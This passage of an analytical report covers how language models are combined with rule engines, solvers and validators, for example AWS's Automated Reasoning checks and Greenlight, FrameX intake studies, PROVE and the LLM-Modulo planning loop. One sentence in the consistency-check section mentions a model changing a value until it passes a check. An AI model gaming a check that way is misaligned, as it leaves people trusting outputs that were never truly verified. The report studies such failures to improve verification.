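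That mistake appears in AWS's guidance. In one example of a corrected rule, the source document requires "12+ months" of employment for parental leave, but the new rule requires more than 12. The solver could not confirm that an employee with exactly 12 months qualifies, although the document grants her the leave. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake with the £500 million insurance limit, but this one is in the rules, so it would affect every employee with exactly 12 months until somebody noticed it.

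The checks can also miss an error if the policy has no variable for it. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checks may return the claim as valid.

### The product in 2026

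According to the user guide, Automated Reasoning checks return findings but don't block anything, so the customer's own software has to determine whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question. The checks work only in US English, and each source document can have at most 50,000 characters, although customers can split longer ones and merge the results.

AWS spent much of 2026 trying to make vetting easier. Since February, each rule has come with a reference to the passage it is based on, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). The service also scores how completely and accurately the rules cover the document. In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) described vetting as customers' biggest source of friction and announced a tool that works out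 what changes would make a policy pass the customer's tests.

That last tool saves effort, but it could weaken the evidence that vetting provides. If software adjusts a policy until it passes 50 tests, the policy may still be wrong about an exception that none of the tests covers, as with the tax programs. Customers would need a second set of tests that the tool never uses.

Every accuracy figure given here for the product comes from Amazon. The consulting firm PwC, the product's launch partner, worked with AWS on a system that checks electricity companies' plans for dealing with power cuts. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) reports that the system brought faster responses and better accuracy, but gives no figures.

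In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of a related service, Greenlight, which checks what AI agents do instead of what chatbots write. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports an argument by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for an agent that takes 1,000 steps, because it would finish without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The figure is closer to 37% ($0.999^{1000} \approx 36.8\%$), if errors are independent and any single one spoils the result.

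*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, a solver checks them for conflicts, and people approve the result. A gateway outside the agent then checks each call the agent makes to a tool, such as a payment system, and blocks any that break the rules. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use the system.

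Greenlight avoids much of the translation problem. A request to refund $200 to an account already has named fields and exact values, so the solver can test it without a model first interpreting a sentence. But a model still has to turn the company's policy into rules, and the outside analysts quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) concentrate on that step. Frank Dickson of Dickson Research considers it real progress that the solver checks the rules before they take effect, including for sequences of calls that are harmless separately but dangerous together. He notes, however, that proving the rules consistent doesn't prove them right, and that the proofs assume the tools' reports are true. If an identity check wrongly reports that a customer is verified, Greenlight will apply its rules correctly to false information. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech adds that a finance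 team can set a limit on refunds, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

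## Long questionnaires and large document sets

A refund question usually involves a handful of rules, but a clinic's intake interview can run to dozens of questions, and one question about a company's contracts can depend on hundreds of documents. Handschuh and colleagues measured how large such tasks can get before a model working alone starts to fail and a hybrid does better. They fixed the designs and criteria before the runs and published the tests that their hybrid lost. But they tested their own rule engine, FrameX, mostly on synthetic tasks and with models from one family.

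### One intake conversation

Suppose an applicant asks a university whether she can join a master's programme. In the hybrid, the interview protocol is a set of rules that determine the next question. The first question is which programme she means. A language model receives only that question and phrases it for her. She replies "the Master".

A second model call, the "judge", checks only whether her reply names Business Innovation or Management. It returns "not answered" with a reason. The rules accept a fact only if the verdict is "answered", so no programme goes into her file and the software asks again. If her second reply also fails, the software refers her to an admissions officer. If she names a programme, the software next asks about her English certificate. The rules then determine whether the interview ends with a check of her record or a notice that the certificate is missing.

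A model working alone gets the whole protocol in its prompt. It has to conduct the interview, keep track of the answers and make the decision.

The judge is the weak point of the hybrid, and even the labels for its verdicts can cause errors. If a caller says "no" when asked about chest pain, the question has been answered, but a judge choosing between "yes" and "no" may return "no" because the caller did. Handschuh and colleagues therefore advise using labels that can't be mistaken for the content of a reply.

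### Where the model alone starts to fail

The break-even study used invented intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions. The model working alone was an unnamed reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Questions in the protocol | Model alone, right decisions | Hybrid, right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 | at least 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 64 | 39 of 60 | all |
| 96 | 31 of 60 | all |

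The model and the hybrid were not measurably different up to 48 questions. The hybrid was right in all 770 of its runs, while the model made 50 errors at the two longest lengths. Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of those errors as unsafe. They put the break-even point at 64 questions, though the model's decline could have started anywhere above 48.

The drop is too sharp to come from errors accumulating at a constant rate. If the model handles each question correctly with probability $s$, independently of the others, it gets an interview of $n$ questions right with probability $s^n$. At 48 questions, it got 58 of 60 interviews right, which implies an error rate of about 0.07% per question. At that rate, it should have got about 57 of 60 right at 64 questions. It got 39, which implies an error rate of about 0.67% per question, nearly ten times as high. The rate at 96 questions was about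 the same as at 64. So the model seems to have become worse at handling each question once the protocol passed some length.

The hybrid made no errors in 770 runs, but it follows the protocol's own rules, so on an invented protocol with a known answer it can hardly go wrong except by misreading a reply. The result suggests that its true error rate on protocols like these is probably below 0.4%, but it is weak evidence of how well the hybrid would handle people who ramble or contradict themselves.

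The reading step was more difficult in a telephone-triage test with 14 simulated callers. The model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in 243. All 37 of the hybrid's errors had the same cause, which the team found by reading the judge's recorded verdicts and reasons. After they corrected the judge in one place, the hybrid got 278 of 280 right. Its score of 199 out of 200 on new callers is better evidence, because the original callers had exposed the fault. The corrected hybrid was as accurate as the model alone, within the margin of error.

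This result supports both sides. On a realistic task, a model alone at first did much better than a hybrid, and the two later did equally well. But the written record let people find the hybrid's fault and remove it with one change. The 280 runs used only 14 callers, so one awkward caller could affect 20 runs.

### Complete lists from 100 agreements

The second large task covered a portfolio of 100 agreements in 376 documents. A model alone correctly answered questions about single decisions and questions that needed a chain of four steps. It failed when the answer was a complete list, such as every agreement with a certain property. At low reasoning effort, it got 0 of 6 such lists exactly right.

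In the hybrid, the model extracted facts from the documents in advance, each with a supporting quotation, and rules compiled the lists from the accepted facts. The hybrid answered 10 of 10 questions correctly. If the extraction was missing something, a completeness check changed the answer to "unknown", so the user never received an incomplete list that looked complete.

A single error makes an exact list wrong. A reader who judges each agreement correctly 99% of the time will get all 100 right only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). This applies to the hybrid too, since a model does its reading. Its rules can't have made the reading more accurate, so much of the gain probably came from giving the model one document at a time. Asking the model the same question about each agreement in a simple loop might have achieved part of that gain with very few rules. The comparison doesn't separate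 the effect of the rules from the effect of reading one document at a time, or show how the model would have done with more reasoning effort.

Other tests confirm that models handle lists especially poorly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models as the supplied text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). Average performance fell by 23.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell fastest on questions that combine several documents. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find every product in a catalogue that met certain criteria. The agent checked 100 products, found no match and concluded that none existed, without checking the rest. A program that compared the number of products checked with the number in the catalogue would have caught this error without evaluating any of the products.

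### Weaker models

Rules helped weaker models more. With its reasoning switched off, the model made the right decision in 10 of 30 conversations alone and in all 30 as part of the hybrid. Handschuh and colleagues also tried six models that run on local hardware, ranging in size from 1 to 70 billion parameters. None of the six met the study's accuracy criterion alone, but in the hybrid, a model with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions. The six models came from different families and only some could reason, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

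Rules can help just by splitting a task into steps. A model with 8 billion parameters had to sort requests into 77 categories. Its accuracy was 6 percentage points higher when rules made it choose a group first and then a category within that group than when one prompt listed all 77. Accuracy fell sharply when the groups were put into a single prompt, so the benefit depended on making separate calls.

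### A quotation rule that rejected correct answers

The hybrid did clearly worse than the model alone in one case. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% at extracting facts from documents by itself but 45% in the hybrid, because FrameX requires word-for-word quotations, which the small model often failed to produce.

Suppose a contract reads "between Beta GmbH (the Provider) and Acme AG (the Customer)". The model correctly reports Beta GmbH as the provider but gives the quotation as "Beta GmbH, the Provider". The program doesn't find those exact words in the contract, so the rule rejects a correct value. If the model reads a share $p$ of values correctly and copies a share $c$ of the matching quotations exactly, only a share $pc$ of all values are both correct and accepted by the hybrid. With $p = 0.60$, a score of 45% requires $c = 0.75$, so one inexact quotation in four would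 be enough to explain the whole drop from 60% to 45%.

Larger models can have this problem too. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment in which the best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced given contract passages exactly only 56% of the time. Short quotations should be easier. In a pilot by Handschuh and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b made 34 remarks about short texts and quoted correctly every time, so the quotation rule rejected nothing. The harm the rule does can vary greatly between models, so a team has to measure its false rejections before relying on it.

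The 15-point loss may also overstate the harm, because a score that counts only correct values penalizes a blank as much as a wrong value. As with missing doses, a blank is usually safer. Whether the strict rule was worth having depends on how many wrong values it stopped.

A looser text match that ignores spacing and punctuation would accept some correct values that an exact match rejects. Alternatively, a program can number the passages in the source, have the model return only a number, and then insert the corresponding passage. The quotation is then always exact, though the model can still choose the wrong passage. At a hackathon in October 2026, one team used a related method for civil-protection alerts, in which code supplied the official hazard terms and the Swiss model Apertus v1.5 8B filled in the rest. The official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts,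 compared with 45% when the model translated freely. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 98% and 71%. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers from the team's files and did not rerun the test.

### What each design costs

A model alone had its clearest advantage over the hybrid in a clean review of five documents. It decided all 12 runs correctly, matching the hybrid's accuracy in a third of the time and at less than half the cost.

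| Task | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Review of five easy documents | 0.28 cents per case | 0.72 cents per case |
| Questions about 100 agreements | 1.2 cents per question | 43.6 cents once, for extraction |
| Interviews of 64 and 96 questions | about the same | about the same |
| Telephone triage | higher cost per call | lower cost per call |

Handschuh and colleagues found no difference in cost between the hybrid and the model alone in interviews once they included the discount that providers give for recently processed text. Without the discount, the hybrid would be cheaper, because the model alone has to process the whole protocol again at every turn, while the hybrid makes only short calls, though at least two per question.

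The extraction for the 100 agreements pays for itself after 36 questions, assuming that answering them with the rules costs nothing more. A company that asks three questions a year has no financial reason to do the extraction, but one that asks about its contracts every day recovers the cost within weeks.

These costs are so small that they shouldn't much affect the choice of method. On the five easy documents the hybrid cost an extra 0.44 cents per case, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one $100 mistake in about 22,700 cases. Twelve correct runs are too few to show whether it would, because they are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. The table also leaves out the time people spend writing and maintaining the rules, which is probably a much larger expense.

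### Faults planted in the rules

Long protocols also contain mistakes that people have to find. Handschuh and colleagues planted faults in protocols written as rules, as ordinary code and as prompts. Models often overlooked unreachable rules, but they almost always noticed contradictory rules and references to unknown facts. They were much worse at noticing missing rules. When the protocol had 64 rules, they noticed the gap in 3 of 10 reviews of the version written as rules and in none of the reviews of the code or prompt versions.

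Long prompts have a drawback even when a model follows them well. A protocol written as sentences has no fixed structure for a rule-analysis program to check, so a missing case can go unnoticed until a real applicant runs into it.

A model was more useful for checking whether a rule change fits its stated purpose. The pilot with gpt-oss:20b used 20 rule changes, each with a written rationale. In 10 of them, the team had planted one decision that contradicted the rationale. The model found the planted decision in 29 of 30 reviews of those changes and returned no remarks in 29 of 30 reviews of the other 10. The changes were short and the contradictions plain, so results could be much worse on harder cases.

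### Would newer models move the break-even?

The number of questions a model can handle probably varies between models, perhaps by a lot. The figure of 64 was measured on one model, and nothing about it suggests a general limit. In a separate test, switching off that model's reasoning was enough to make it fail most conversations.

The sharp drop may persist after the specific number is out of date. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models) between 10 and 160 writing rules at once, such as word counts, required words and an exact opening. With 80 rules, none produced a fully correct text in 160 attempts. If the rules were independent, each model must have followed fewer than about 95% of them. Eliav also cites an earlier study of 20 models in which the strongest held steady up to a certain number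 of instructions and then declined quickly.

That task is harsher than an interview because all 80 rules applied to the same short text, whereas most rules in an intake protocol don't affect the decision for a given person. In a simpler task, Kutomanov had seven mostly small models copy a text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The number of rules at which a model still made half of its replacements correctly ranged from 10 to 36, so it is unwise to assume that one model's break-even applies to another. Some errors came from applying a rule to a word it didn't cover, and a test of only the listed replacements would miss them.

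Length may also affect some kinds of rule more than others. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Gamage in which Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of its prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, while it kept performing every required action. If other models behave similarly, a long interview could appear to go smoothly while the model breaks more of its prohibitions. This would fit the high share of unsafe errors in the break-even study, although the paper doesn't establish their cause.

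A strong model working alone can still use fixed rules, because it can turn a 96-question protocol into a program and run it, as GPT-6 did with tax forms. A user might see only a model at work, but fixed rules would be choosing the questions. It would then matter who checks those rules.

### When a hybrid is needed

Handschuh and colleagues recommend the simplest design that meets the requirement, and say a hybrid is needed if any of six conditions holds. Some of these conditions are based on their measurements, and others on what an organisation has to guarantee.

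| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| There are many rules or the process is long (from about 64 rules in one conversation) | Measured, on synthetic protocols |
| The answer combines many objects, as in lists, counts and totals | Measured, with the model alone at low effort |
| A weaker, local or cheaper model has to do the work | Measured, but the strict quotation rule gave the opposite result |
| The rules change, and someone must check each change before it takes effect | A requirement, with measurements of how well the checks work |
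| The model acts, and some actions must never happen | A requirement, with little measurement |
| The decision needs a proof or an audit trail | A requirement |

The first three conditions would no longer be reasons to build a hybrid if a model alone produced exact lists from 100 agreements and handled 96 questions without error. The other three don't depend on the model being bad at the task.

FrameX has no measurements for the condition about forbidden actions. The nearest evidence comes from another hackathon entry, an agent that used Apertus v1.5 8B to decide which invoices to pay. Of 300 synthetic invoices that it should have refused, the agent paid 178 when it used only the model, 89 when it used only code checks, and none when either could stop a payment. The combination also held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. The model and the checks evidently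 made different mistakes, because independent errors would have let about 53 bad invoices through. On an earlier set, which the team ran blind before adding further checks, the combination still paid 29 of 600, so that version did not fully prevent forbidden payments. Any payment that neither the model nor a rule flags will still go through.

Two other studies show how the need for an audit can justify a hybrid that is no more accurate. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), a model given a list of danger signs found 57% of emergencies. It found 84% when the prompt instead contained the clinicians' decision tree, written as structured rules. TRACE, a design that lets people audit which rules led to a decision, found 81%, and the margins of error for these last two results overlap. Writing the rules down produced nearly all the gain, even when the model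 applied them itself. TRACE added the audit trail without measurably reducing accuracy, and it was slightly faster.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) found a similar tie in an invented screening task. A leading language model, given the past records and the published rule, decided 347 of 360 cases correctly, against 348 for a network whose learned exceptions people can check and withdraw. The researchers also made the same call to the language model twice, asking it to state the rule it was using. Its answers to the test cases were identical both times, but the two stated rules would have given different results on 450 other valid cases. This is only one pair of calls, but an auditor who had approved the first stated rule could not have been sure that the model was using it.

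## Consistency checks on whole reports and datasets

An incomplete list of contracts can look complete. Tables of figures are easier to check because totals, percentages and repeated numbers have to agree with each other. Suppose a clinical trial report contains this invented table of what happened to its patients:

| | Drug | Placebo | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment | 198 | 101 | 299 |
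| Stopped because of side effects | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Stopped for another reason | 18 | 14 | 30 |
| All patients | 240 | 120 | 360 |

Every number passes a field check, since each is a whole number no larger than its group. But the placebo column adds up to 122, not 120, and the third row adds up to 32, not 30. If only one number is wrong, it must be the 14, which is in both the row and the column that fail, and it should be 12.

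### What a total can reveal

Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, worked out which errors a total can expose. Their system turns scanned election returns into data. Vision-language models read the figures, and a program accepts a candidate's column only if it adds up to the printed total. Let $e_i$ be the error in reading row $i$ and $e_t$ the error in reading the total. If the printed figures agree and no row is missing, the column passes whenever

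$$\sum_i e_i = e_t$$

A single wrong number always breaks this equation. But two errors can cancel out, and the sums still hold if two rows are swapped or a column is filed under the wrong candidate's name. In the trial table, staff might have recorded two placebo patients under "another reason" when they had stopped because of side effects. The placebo figures would then be 5 and 14, the totals 29 and 32, and every row and column would still add up.

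Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, the program accepted 2,042, released 118 with a warning that the book's own figures did not add up, and withheld 41. Zhou and Snyder could compare 934 of the accepted columns with official county returns, and 933 of their sums matched. The exception was a Rock County column that added up to 20,690, the same as the total read from the book, but the official figure was 20,890. Either two errors cancelled out or the book differed from the official count.

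The program never fills a gap by subtraction. In one Iowa table from 1916, one figure was illegible. The other 75 added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, which would leave 267 for the missing figure. Writing in 267 would make the column add up even if other figures were wrong, so the total could no longer be used to check them. A model that changes the amoxicillin label until it passes creates the same problem.

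### Finding the numbers that should agree

In most reports, the hard part of checking consistency is finding the numbers that represent the same fact. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Chinese financial reports. Simple code can compare two numbers, but an auditor's report contains about 8,800 of them, which makes tens of millions of pairs.

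Pang and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model found 87% of the pairs of numbers in auditors' reports that state the same fact, and 87% of the pairs it proposed were right. A report has about 1,130 true pairs, so roughly 150 of the proposed ones would be wrong, and each of those would cause a false alarm if its two numbers differed. The method also can't test a number that appears only once. They found that over 20% of the facts recur, which leaves up to 80% untested.

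*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a checker for clinical trial tables that also separates reading from arithmetic. A language model links each row and column label to a standard term, and programmed validators do all the calculations. One validator recomputes every percentage as $100n/N$. Another checks that no subgroup of side effects has more patients than the group it belongs to, and others compare patient numbers across tables.

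A rule can't test a row whose label the program doesn't recognise. If a row is labelled "Discontinued, other" and the program searches for "Stopped for another reason", the rule never runs. No error appears, so the table seems to have passed.

Lu and colleagues generated ten synthetic reports of a lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. When the labels had the expected wording, every automated version of PROVE found every error. The results changed when the researchers reworded some of the labels:

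| Who or what interpreted the labels | Planted errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Program, exact wording | 53% | 99% |
| Program, similar spelling | 59% | 99% |
| Language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 99% | 100% |
| Biostatisticians reviewing by hand | 47% | 53% |

The three automated versions used the same validators, so the difference in their results comes entirely from how they read the labels. Here, a model made hand-written rules much more useful.

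PROVE found 99% of the planted errors, but it may find a smaller share of the errors in a real report, because the planted errors were all of kinds that its rules cover. Lu and colleagues call the result "within-library recall" for that reason. If the rules cover a share $c$ of real errors, PROVE would find about $0.99c$ of all real errors, but nobody has measured $c$. Lu and colleagues cite published corrections to briefing documents for the US Food and Drug Administration's cancer-drug advisers, and plan to use such corrections to extend the rules. Running PROVE on the uncorrected documents before extending the rules would give a rough estimate of $c$.

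The human result is a weak baseline. Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one report for 15 minutes to about an hour, but drug companies also have a second programmer recalculate the results independently. The reviewers often flagged a number near the altered one, which counted as a false alarm. The study also didn't have a model check the figures by itself, so it can't show that the programmed validators were necessary, since a model could write and run its own code for the sums.

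### Comparing a report with its case file

Much of a report is text, which has no totals to check. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system built with a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Confidentiality rules prevent him from sending case files to an outside provider, so a small local model with 8 billion parameters drafts the reports.

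Before the model writes a chapter, a set of rules checks whether the case file contains enough information. For a description of the damage, the file must contain either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, an account of the damage and the party involved. If the file has neither combination, the program doesn't call the model.

The program then compares the draft with the case file in both directions. Anything that appears only in the draft may be invented, and anything that appears only in the file may be missing from the draft. For dates and serial numbers, the program uses text patterns, so it accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but flags a serial number with one changed character. For free text, it calculates how similar the sentences are. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check 100 times, with errors they had introduced themselves:

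| Type of content | False entries caught | Missing entries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

The rules that run before drafting caught every missing item that they required.

The 83% is low for an exact comparison. The program can hardly miss a changed character once it has found a serial number, so most of the misses probably came from patterns that failed to find the entry in the text. Free text is harder to check because a false sentence can look much like a true one, as with "the pump was dropped" and "the pump was not dropped". If a draft contained three false statements and the chances of catching them were independent, the program would catch all three only about 37% of the time ($0.72^3$). The tests also included correct statements, but the paper doesn't report how many the program wrongly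 flagged.

The expert timed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. He worked 30% faster with the system, spending half as much time on writing but twice as much on the final review. These figures imply that review took up at most about 13% of his time before and at most about 38% with HAIMEDA. Six reports by one person are too few to estimate the time saved reliably. Sigloch and Benzmüller also didn't test the system with individual parts removed, so how much each part contributed is unknown.

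### Copying known values by code

HAIMEDA checks whether the model has copied a serial number correctly. A program can avoid that error by copying the number itself. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a project that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. The first version used a single prompt to generate the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none had content in all the required sections. A crew reading an empty list of pending tasks could have concluded that no tasks were pending.

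The team checked each field of the summary to see whether its value was already in the log. More than half of the values were, including times, severity levels and operators' descriptions, so code now copies them. The model assigns each log entry to a section and fills in the fields that need interpretation. If it returns a different severity from the one in the log, the program keeps the original and records the disagreement.

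On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all the required content rose from 0% to 47%, then to 73% and then to 100%. The last two gains came from changing how the program handles empty sections. In every log whose summary still failed after the first change, the operator had recorded no system conditions. The program now adds an entry saying what it checked and that it found nothing, so readers can tell a quiet shift from a broken summary.

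The 100% shows only that the required sections have content. If the model overlooks a task in the handover note, the summary will say there are no follow-up tasks and still pass. In Microsoft's published code, a log entry won't appear in any section if the model doesn't assign it to one. Counting the entries before and after would reveal the missing entry, but wouldn't detect one in the wrong section. The evidence for copying is much stronger, because a copied value always matches the log. A better model might fill every section without help, but copying is so easy that there is little reason to have any model retype a timestamp.

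### Rules with nothing to check

In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026), of the French company CLEARSY, apply rules to data for ETCS, the European signalling system that sends trains limits on how far and how fast they may go. Claude drafted the rules and the programs that convert the files, and engineers are reviewing its work. A solver applies the rules. For example, it tests every pair of balises, the beacons between the rails, that belong to the same group and lie on the same stretch of track, and reports any pair less than 5 metres apart.

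The team has catalogued 147 rules from the official specifications, but a program can check only 43 of them from the track layout. Checking the rest requires other things, such as a simulation of the train's onboard computer. So far the team has formalised 22 of the 43 and added 60 engineering rules of its own. Track data that passed all 82 rules would have been checked against only 15% of the catalogued rules.

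In a test on data with planted faults, the solver applied 42 rules. Twenty-eight passed, seven failed, each because of a planted fault, and seven returned "none" because the data contained nothing for them to test. The "none" result is useful because a rule that never ran is easily mistaken for one that passed, which is how PROVE's exact-wording version missed nearly half of the planted errors.

Claude also wrote a scenario file for CLEARSY's train simulator. The file parsed correctly and survived conversion to another format and back, but the simulator could not load it. Lecomte and Germain present this as their main example of a check stopping a plausible but invalid output. However, the file failed because it lacked two digital fingerprints, which a separate program has to calculate. The simulator would presumably have rejected a perfect track layout without them, and it might have loaded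 a dangerous one that had them. The incident is a good reason to test a file in the program that will use it, as programmers do with test suites, but it gives little evidence about whether the checks would stop unsafe track data.

A scenario can also follow every rule and still fail at its purpose. Lecomte and Germain give the example of an exercise meant to train drivers to handle a loss of radio contact, but set on a line whose level of ETCS doesn't use radio.

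### When consistent data are wrong

A wrong value can be dangerous when it looks plausible. In December 2019, a French high-speed train crossed to the neighbouring track near La Milesse at 165 km/h, over points whose geometry allows only 100. The driver had obeyed the signalling system, which displayed a limit of 170. No one was hurt. According to the official investigation, BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), someone had entered the wrong limit in the signalling data. The first check missed it, later checks relied on the same wrong data, and nobody carried out the required validation of that speed limit.

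The value was plausible because another crossover nearby does have a limit of 170. It would also pass one of CLEARSY's current rules, which requires speed limits to be positive. BEA-TT recommended using formal methods to validate such data. A solver could have caught this error only if it also had the geometry of the points from a separate source.

PROVE, HAIMEDA, CLEARSY's pipeline and Microsoft's pipeline each have a similar blind spot:

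| System | What it compares | An error it would pass | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE | Figures in a trial's tables | Side effects recorded under the wrong reason from the start | Patients' medical records |
| HAIMEDA | The draft and the case file | A wrong serial number in the case file | The device itself |
| CLEARSY's pipeline | Track data and the coded rules | A limit of 170 km/h on a 100 km/h crossover | Design drawings or a survey of the track |
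| Microsoft's pipeline | The summary, the log and the list of required sections | A fault that the operator never logged | The machine's own sensor records |

The outside source also has to be independent of the data it checks. In 2017, four trains ran on a Welsh line without receiving its temporary speed limits, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Signallers were supposed to confirm on a screen that the system had loaded the limits. But the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found, in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), that a single software weakness affected both the upload and the screen, so the screen showed the limits as loaded when they were not.

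Evidence from one medical journal suggests that checkers find more false data when they can look beyond a report's summary figures. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. Carlisle found false data in 6 of the 373 trials (2%) that came with only summary figures, and in 67 of the 153 (44%) that came with data on each patient. The second group was not a random sample, so part of the gap may reflect which trials were in it. But summary figures do hide some signs of fabrication, such as two patients with identical rows of measurements.

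Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, also concluded that finding problematic trials often depends on patient-level data, and noted that these are often unavailable after publication, so it is better to request them beforehand. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that the same journal requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers over nine months. With those files, a program could recalculate the tables instead of only comparing them with each other. If someone had invented the patients carefully enough, the recalculated tables would still match, and only the hospital's own records could expose the fraud.

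## Plans, programs and proofs

Detecting invented patients in a trial report requires outside records, but a program can check some outputs in full without them. It can use a puzzle's rules to determine whether a plan solves the puzzle, and the rules of logic to determine whether a proof is valid. If each check takes little compute, the model can also try again as often as the compute budget allows.

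### Plans that a program can simulate

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues built a general argument on such checks in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Take the classic test problem Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Suppose block B sits on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. The LLM-Modulo loop could run like this:

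1. The model proposes a plan: pick up A and put it on B.
2. The checker simulates the plan and stops at the first step, because B is on top of A.
3. The program puts this error into a new prompt.
4. The model proposes another plan: lift B off A, put B on the table, pick up A and put it on B.
5. The checker simulates all four steps, compares the final position with the goal and accepts the plan.

This is a whole-output check because whether "pick up A" is allowed depends on the earlier steps. The full framework can include people and several checkers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics. The model may also translate plans into the critics' format or help experts describe the problem.

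Kambhampati mainly argues that the checker guarantees the correctness of an accepted plan. A weak model may take many attempts or never find a plan, but any plan that passes the simulation is still correct. The guarantee holds only for the world as the checker describes it. If someone has glued B to A, the plan will still pass the check, but the robot won't be able to carry it out.

In figures from 2024, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal, while GPT-4 with a sound checker solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 12% is an average over several kinds of problem. The checker's explanations may have mattered less than its rejection of bad plans. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time ($1 - 0.88^{15}$)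 without any explanations.

Reasoning models have made the 12% figure out of date. Later in 2024, Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all ordinary Blocksworld problems by itself, but only about half when the researchers replaced the action names with misleading ones. In a 2025 comparison by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, GPT-5 alone solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, an established planning program, and it too did worse with disguised names. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loop is probably no longer necessary for solving small puzzles. But a simulation takes almost no computing time, and it shows that a particular plan works, which a model's success rate can't do.

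### Retrying until something passes

The Blocksworld checker never accepts a wrong plan. Most validators sometimes do, and then retrying has a limit that follows from the precision formula.

Take one problem and independent attempts. As before, $p$ is the chance that the model is right, and the validator accepts right answers with probability $r$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Each attempt is therefore right and accepted with probability $a = pr$, and accepted at all with probability $s = pr + (1-p)f$. The model keeps trying until the validator accepts something, up to $N$ attempts. The chance that attempt $k$ is the first accepted one and is right is $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding these up gives

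$$P(\text{right answer accepted}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the validator accepts an output within $N$ attempts. Dividing by it leaves $a/s$, the precision of a single attempt, so the result does not depend on $N$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this as a special case of a formula that also covers several models sharing the work.

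With the 30% model and the validator from the earlier example ($r = 0.95$, $f = 0.20$), retrying gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% |

Ten attempts more than double the number of both right and wrong answers. A user who sees only accepted answers gets more of them but has no more reason to trust any one of them.

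Questions with no right answer are the worst case, because $p$ is zero and every acceptance is false. A validator that wrongly accepts 5% of answers would accept at least one of ten independent attempts 40% of the time. This may partly explain why the lenient checkers in the ARc study ended up approving answers to most of the unanswerable questions.

### Why later acceptances are worse

Precision stays constant only for a single problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that precision falls across a mixture of easy and hard problems. The model usually solves easy problems on the first attempt, so most retries go to hard problems, where a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

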